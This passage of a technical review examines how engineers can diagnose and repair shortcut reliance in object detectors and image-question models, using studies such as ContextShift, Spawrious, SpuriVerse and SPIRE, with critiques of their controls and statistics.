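The percentages are relative, so a detector that originally missed 10% of objects would miss about 33% after a 227% increase.

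Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar surroundings suppress detections, so that the detector produces no usable box for the object rather than mistaking it for something else. The increase in misses supports this, but the fall in total detections is weaker evidence. The new backgrounds had been screened for detectable objects, so they offered fewer opportunities for false detections than the originals. When the researchers instead spread the backgrounds evenly across the range of how often object and place occur together, D-FINE's total detections still fell by 36.5%, even though it missed 11% fewer objects than in the original photographs, so missed objects cannot explain that fall.

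In the same comparison, the size of the effect depended heavily on the choice of backgrounds. When backgrounds were spread by raw frequency, the change in misses ranged from −15% to +23% across the five detectors. When they were sorted by a meaningless measure, the similarity in spelling between descriptions with and without the place, misses rose by 40% to 126%. The 227% figure therefore applies to one mixture of backgrounds, in which very unsuitable and very suitable places count heavily.

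### Why middling backgrounds worked best

Detectors did best on backgrounds of middling compatibility. The researchers also measured how often a detector produced any box that overlapped the pasted object well, even with a confidence of only 1%. This table divides the backgrounds into fifths and averages over the detectors:

| Compatibility of background | Change in share of objects with a box | Change in confidence where a box remained |
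|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest | −9.9% | −0.6% |

The objects in the middle row serve as a control because they went through the same cutting and pasting. Traces of editing therefore probably account for little of the 22.5% loss on the least suitable backgrounds. The pattern also held across five ways of blending the object into the scene, from raw pasting to heavy smoothing. The most direct control would be to paste the object back onto its own background, but none of the five did this.

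The confidence column somewhat understates the loss of confidence because it excludes objects whose best box fell below 1% confidence. These objects are counted as having no box. But lowering the detection threshold recovered only some of the missing objects, which supports the claim that many had no usable box at all.

As a further check on the effects of editing, Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted about 36,000 objects in the unedited photographs by their compatibility with the scene. Misses were again lowest in the middle fifth. They were 29% to 66% higher in the least compatible fifth and 8% to 23% higher in the most compatible fifth. Pasting can't explain this pattern, but the data are observational, and the most compatible fifth may contain objects that are harder to detect, such as the many small cups and bottles in kitchens.

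The researchers suggest that in a highly suitable scene, the detector relies on the object having a particular size, position and lighting, which a pasted object may not have. That could explain the results on the edited pictures, but it is a less natural explanation for those on the unedited pictures, where the objects were photographed in place.

### Whether moving or rotating an object isolates context

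Zlotnikov and colleagues also changed one object within its original photograph and filled the hole it left. They treat these edits as changes of context, because they alter how the object relates to its surroundings. Most of them also alter the object's appearance. These are the average changes in misses of the edited object:

| Edit | Change in misses | Range over detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate | +93.5% | +61.9% to +147.0% |
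| Shrink | +106.2% | +41.4% to +168.1% |
| Move | +16.4% | −0.2% to +40.7% |
| Enlarge | −8.5% | −12.3% to −5.4% |

(The paper's summary gives −16.4% for moving, but its results for the five detectors average +16.4%.)

Shrinking an object removes detail, which makes it hard to detect in any scene. An odd size for the scene is probably not the main problem, because enlarging the object reduced misses. Similarly, Ollikka and colleagues found that rotation lowered accuracy even for objects with no background. In ContextShift, detectors also did better on upside-down objects than on sideways ones, though not as well as on upright ones, and an upside-down car is at least as strange in a street as one on its side. The object's outline is therefore a more likely explanation than its relation to the scene.

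Of these tests, moving the object best isolates the effect of context because the object's size and orientation stay the same, and moving it had a much smaller effect than the other changes. To separate context from appearance in the other cases, engineers could make the same rotation on a plain background. If rotation causes as many extra misses there as in the street, the street scene contributes little to them.

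### Shortcuts planted on purpose

In real photographs, nobody knows for certain which features a model uses, so it is hard to tell whether a diagnosis is right. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of 152,064 realistic images with known shortcuts, as Colored MNIST had done with digits. An image generator produced pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, and a captioning model helped remove those without a visible dog.

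In the "one-to-one" versions, each breed has its own usual background in training. The background accounts for 97% of the breed's pictures in one environment and 87% in the other, and the remaining pictures of all four breeds share a single neutral background. In testing, the backgrounds change places. This is the arrangement in the hardest version:

| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in testing | Breed the test background suggests |
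|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Dachshund |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Labrador |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Corgi |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Bulldog |

The last column lists the four mistakes that a model should make if it follows the background. A model that only struggles with new combinations could confuse any two breeds, so checking which mistakes a model makes can test whether it follows the background. Lynch and colleagues found that the most common mistake of an ordinarily trained network (ERM) was to call dachshunds Labradors, and they show bulldogs on mountains that it called dachshunds.

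All the training methods scored 98% to 99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds. On the hardest one-to-one test, the larger of two networks scored 71.3% with ERM, 74.9% with IRM and 79.7% with CORAL. CORAL makes the averages and correlations of learned features similar across environments. With the smaller network, IRM averaged 60.6% over all six versions of the dataset, below ERM's 63.1%.

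The "many-to-many" versions link pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the hardest version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches in the first training environment, and Labradors and corgis only on mountains. In the second, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only in snow, and Labradors and corgis only in deserts. In testing, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. No background occurs in both training environments, so comparing the environments cannot show that a background's relation to the breeds is unstable. ERM scored 58.7% and IRM 60.9%.

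Engineers could use such a dataset to test a diagnostic method before trusting it on their own model. They should still confirm that the network uses the planted shortcut, since networks sometimes don't. Even then, they know only which word was in the generator's prompt, and changing that word can change more than the background. A picture of a "jungle" may also be darker than one of a "desert" or show the dog in a different pose, so a method that identifies darkness as the shortcut is not necessarily wrong.

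### Models that take images and text

Engineers can more directly ask models that answer questions about pictures what they relied on. Lopez-Paz hoped that written reasoning would reveal spurious features. Recent tests suggest that engineers should check that reasoning by editing the picture.

Ding and colleagues asked six models to explain their answers to questions about 300 images, 80 of them driving scenes. They then edited up to two of the features each explanation cited and asked the questions again. For example, if a model had cited a stop sign's octagonal shape, they would change the shape. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave an answer and explanation consistent with the edited image in 60% of cases. For driving scenes, the six models ranged from 47% to 65%.

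A model can keep the same answer and still pass. If it recognizes a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can still recognize the car without headlights, as long as it stops citing them. Ding and colleagues also note that a pass shows only that these edits exposed no inconsistency, not that the explanation describes what happened inside the model.

Explanations can also leave out features that matter. In the object-removal study, models' explanations often omitted an object whose removal strongly changed the answers, and included others whose removal had little effect. Engineers who edited only the features cited in a model's explanations would miss other features that affect its answers.

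Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o and human reviewers to pick out 194 errors that might be due to a misleading feature, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. For each suspected feature, they used an image generator to make ten scenes with it and ten without. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

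That test is better than relying on the reviewers' guesses, but it uses only ten pictures per group. A model with a true accuracy of 50% in both groups would pass the threshold by chance about 13% of the time, and each case had three chances to pass because it was tested on three models. The generator also drew each scene from scratch, so the two groups may differ in more than the umbrella.

### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

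If a model fails because it relies on a certain feature, retraining it on data where that feature doesn't predict the label should reduce the failures. To check this, engineers compare the retrained model with one that received the same amount of additional ordinary data. They test both on new, unedited photographs, since a model trained on edited pictures may have learned to recognize the edits.

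Suppose a detector misses more trucks away from roads. Engineers retrain it in three ways, with 5,000 extra pictures each time, and get these invented results on new photographs:

| Extra training pictures | Missed on roads | Missed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| Ordinary photographs | 9% | 26% |
| Trucks pasted onto other roads | 9% | 25% |
| Trucks pasted onto other kinds of background | 10% | 15% |

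The last kind of training reduces misses away from roads by 15 points, but training with pasted trucks that kept the link to roads would have achieved 5 of those points. The other 10 points support the diagnosis. The lack of improvement on roads also supports it, because a general benefit from training should have reduced misses there too.

SPIRE's edits are designed not to create a new shortcut. Suppose a training set of 200 photographs contains 90 with both a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person and 90 with neither. If engineers only covered the people in photographs with rackets, every grey box would indicate a racket. Plumb and colleagues instead cover the person in some of these photographs and the racket in others, and paste rackets or people into photographs that have neither. This produces 90 photographs in each of the four groups, and a racket appears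 in exactly half of the photographs that have a grey box or pasted object.

On the full COCO dataset, the repair reduced the difference in recognition between photographs with and without the misleading object by an average of 14.2%. The network became worse at recognizing rackets next to people and better at recognizing them alone, as expected from the diagnosis. Average precision rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on one outside collection of objects in unusual settings. On another, it rose from 20.3 to 20.7, which is less than the variation between runs.

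Plumb and colleagues did not compare their method with training on additional ordinary photographs, but in a smaller experiment they tried other ways of choosing which objects to cover with grey boxes. Networks trained with these alternatives were less accurate on a test in which the misleading object was equally common with and without the target. This suggests that breaking the correlation helped, beyond any general benefit from training on edited pictures.

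In ContextShift, Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M eight times, each time adding about 11,000 pictures with a different kind of edit. All eight versions did better than the original training on unedited photographs, and noise backgrounds helped most. Because every kind of edit helped, the improvement can't show which diagnosis was right. The researchers argue that the gains must come from the edits because repeating training images usually does not help, but they did not train a version with 11,000 additional ordinary photographs. Retraining in *Causal Scene BERT* also could not single out a diagnosis, because pictures of any one vehicle group helped with all the others.

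Scores on rotated objects and on new backgrounds each rose most after training with the same kind of edit. On rotated objects, the score relative to unedited photographs rose from 0.59 to 0.82 after training with rotated objects, but to at most 0.66 after any other training. On new backgrounds, it rose from 0.35 to 0.39 after training with new backgrounds, and to at most 0.36 after any other training. The paper also reports that training with new backgrounds raised performance on other kinds of edit by 11.3 points, but that figure compares an average over four kinds of edit with a baseline averaged over five. When both averages cover the same four kinds, the gain is about 0.8 points.

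Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on generated pictures with misleading features, then tested them on photographs with misleading features of other types. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% for one model and from 41.6% to 80.0% for the other. More ordinary training does not explain these gains, because models fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary questions reached only 34.4% and 48.8%.

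But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2% for the first model and from 73.4% to 56.8% for the second. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had relied on shortcuts for their usual performance. The models may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which would raise accuracy on misleading pictures but lower it on ordinary ones. Training on misleading scenes mixed with matching ordinary ones from the same generator would make that strategy less useful.

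Even a well-controlled repair may not identify the exact feature the model relied on. Putting trucks on new backgrounds breaks their link with roads, but also with lane markings, other vehicles and a certain kind of light. A failed repair doesn't refute the diagnosis, because the new pictures may be too few or the model may come to rely on another sign of the same background. Engineers can narrow down the explanation by repeating the original edit on the retrained model. If replacing the road now causes fewer misses than before, relative to the control edit, the repair has reduced the model's dependence on the road or on something that changes with it.
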